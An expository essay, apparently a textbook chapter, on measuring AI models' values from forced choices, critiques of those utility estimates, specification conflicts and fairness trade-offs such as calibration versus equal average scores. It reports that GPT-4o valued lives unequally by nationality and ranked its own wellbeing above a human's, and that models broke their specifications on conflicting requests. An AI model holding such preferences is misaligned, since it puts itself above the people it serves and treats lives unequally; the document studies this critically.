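Chatbots do not come with separate values for researchers to inspect. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore worked backwards from choices. They gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, so that

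$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average utility of outcome $x$, $\sigma_x^2$ is how much it varies, and $\Phi$ converts the difference into a probability. For amounts of a single good, such as $N$ lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also report that the model ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

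These ratios are easy to over-interpret. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is

$$e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}.$$

When the gap between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is 0.5, the rate is 1.6 to 1 if $a = 1$ but 12 to 1 if $a = 0.2$. A small $a$ means the model's choices hardly depend on how many lives are at stake. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference between countries combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives.

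The choices were quite consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them or relabelled the options.

However, all those variations kept the forced choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the country comparison on GPT-4o, using rating scales. The model again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair. In a separate experiment with survey questions, trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the answers, often moved models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries' human populations.

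The neutral answers do not show that the forced choices were meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal. They also allowed for indifference by averaging over both orders of the options. GPT-4o sometimes picked "A" whichever option came first, as when it compared a car with $3,000, and the averaging counts this as a tie. But Khan and colleagues show that the exchange rate depends on both the model and the question format. That rate matters more for a system that must send an ambulance to one of two places than for a chatbot that can say it has no preference.

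Even the amounts of money a model gives can depend on how the question is asked. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model says that someone would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, it should also say that the person would be indifferent between them if the first cost $100 more. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed persistently and by large amounts. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, but they show that a utility fitted to one kind of question may not predict a model's answers to another.

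### Preferences that do not motivate

A fitted utility would explain more if it also predicted what a model does when it isn't asked to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake for each.

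| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Urging the model to do well against not doing so | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The models could write better, and the judges could recognise better writing, but promising a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The result for harmful causes shows that models do not always ignore what the sponsor will fund. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the result may reflect a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than a weighing of outcomes.

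Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But those questions are closer to the original test than an essay is, because they also ask the model to choose or judge.

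Mazeika and colleagues also found that linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations, and in larger models the probes did so almost as well as the choices allowed. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, the model may not use this information when it chooses. For now, the exchange rates describe how a model answers a certain kind of question, whereas the separate Q-values of a game-playing agent explain its choices.

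### Conflicts that the rules leave open

Developers also write model specifications, which describe how they want models to behave, but they often don't state which principle should take priority when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by taking random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and having language models write requests that bring the two values into conflict. One request was for a business pitch that promises a 50% saving and leaves out every caveat.

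Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth and OpenAI models efficiency.

Disagreement between models often pointed to a fault in the rules. Five OpenAI models all broke, or may have broken, OpenAI's specification on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% of those where they mostly agreed. In some cases no answer could comply, because helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions. The three AI models that judged compliance agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

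These results describe what the models do, but they don't show how much of one value a model trades for another, or why. Zhang and colleagues say the differences between companies could come from the original training data, later training or the specifications. Developers can still use the results to find trade-offs that training settled without anyone deciding on them.

### Trade-offs that arithmetic forces

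A system can also appear to sacrifice one good for another when no system could have had both. For example, a hospital might want a risk score to be calibrated, so that among patients in any group who score 80%, 80% turn out to be ill. It might also want the average score of ill patients to be the same in every group, and the same for healthy patients. In 2016, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score generally cannot meet both requirements.

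For example, two groups could have 100 patients each, with 50 ill in the first and 32 in the second, and a score could give every patient either 80% or 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who score 80% | 50, of whom 40 are ill | 20, of whom 16 are ill |
| Patients who score 20% | 50, of whom 10 are ill | 80, of whom 16 are ill |
| Average score of ill patients | 68% | 50% |
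| Average score of healthy patients | 32% | 24% |

The score is calibrated in both groups, but ill patients in group 2 get lower scores and could more easily miss out on treatment. A different calibrated score would not solve the problem. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is ill, $y$ the average score of its ill patients and $x$ that of its healthy patients. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $p$, so

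$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so $p$ must be the same. The only exception is a perfect score, with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. So when the groups have different rates of illness and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the three conditions must fail.

An auditor who found the gap between 68% and 50% could not conclude that the optimisation had put a low value on group 2. Somebody may have chosen calibration over equal averages, but the conflict between the two was not anyone's choice. The trade-off in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost did depend on a choice, because Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group just by changing the outcome it predicted. To tell the two kinds of trade-off apart, an auditor has to know which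 alternatives were possible, and an explanation of one model does not show that.

### A frontier drawn for the model alone

Researchers often plot accuracy against a measure of fairness for many possible models and invite policymakers to choose a point on the frontier. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, objects that such a plot describes models in isolation, while people care about the decisions that result from using them. The plot also may not show a real trade-off. Requiring fairness rules out some models, which can't raise the best achievable accuracy but may not lower it either, because many models often fit about equally well.

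Measurement can also create a conflict between fairness and accuracy. If the records understate illness in one group, as health-care spending did for Black patients, a model that is fairer about real illness will look less accurate. Fazelpour argues that the hospital should then fix the measure before choosing a point on the frontier. The arithmetic of Kleinberg and colleagues has the same weakness, because $p$ is the rate of illness in the records.

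The ranking of two models can reverse when people work alongside them. Fazelpour gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, and lower numbers in it mean fewer errors.

| | First kind of case | Second kind of case | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expert with model 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
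| Expert with model 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Model 1 is more accurate alone, but the expert is more accurate working with model 2 because it is strongest where the expert is weak. If model 2 were also easier to understand, a plot that left out the expert would suggest that the hospital had to give up accuracy for interpretability, even though pairing the expert with model 2 would provide both.

The example assumes that each case goes to the expert or the model, whichever handles that kind of case better. If the hospital split the cases at random, the expert would average 0.55 with model 1 and 0.575 with model 2, and model 1 would be the better choice again. Model 2 is therefore better only if the expert knows when to rely on it. An explanation that showed where the model tends to fail could provide that knowledge.

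Effects can also change over time. Fazelpour describes a lender that approves more applicants from a disadvantaged group to equalise approval rates. If many of these applicants can't repay, the defaults damage their credit and widen the gap that the lender meant to close. Even if the lender's model were on the frontier and its explanation were perfectly accurate, no one could have predicted the defaults from those facts.
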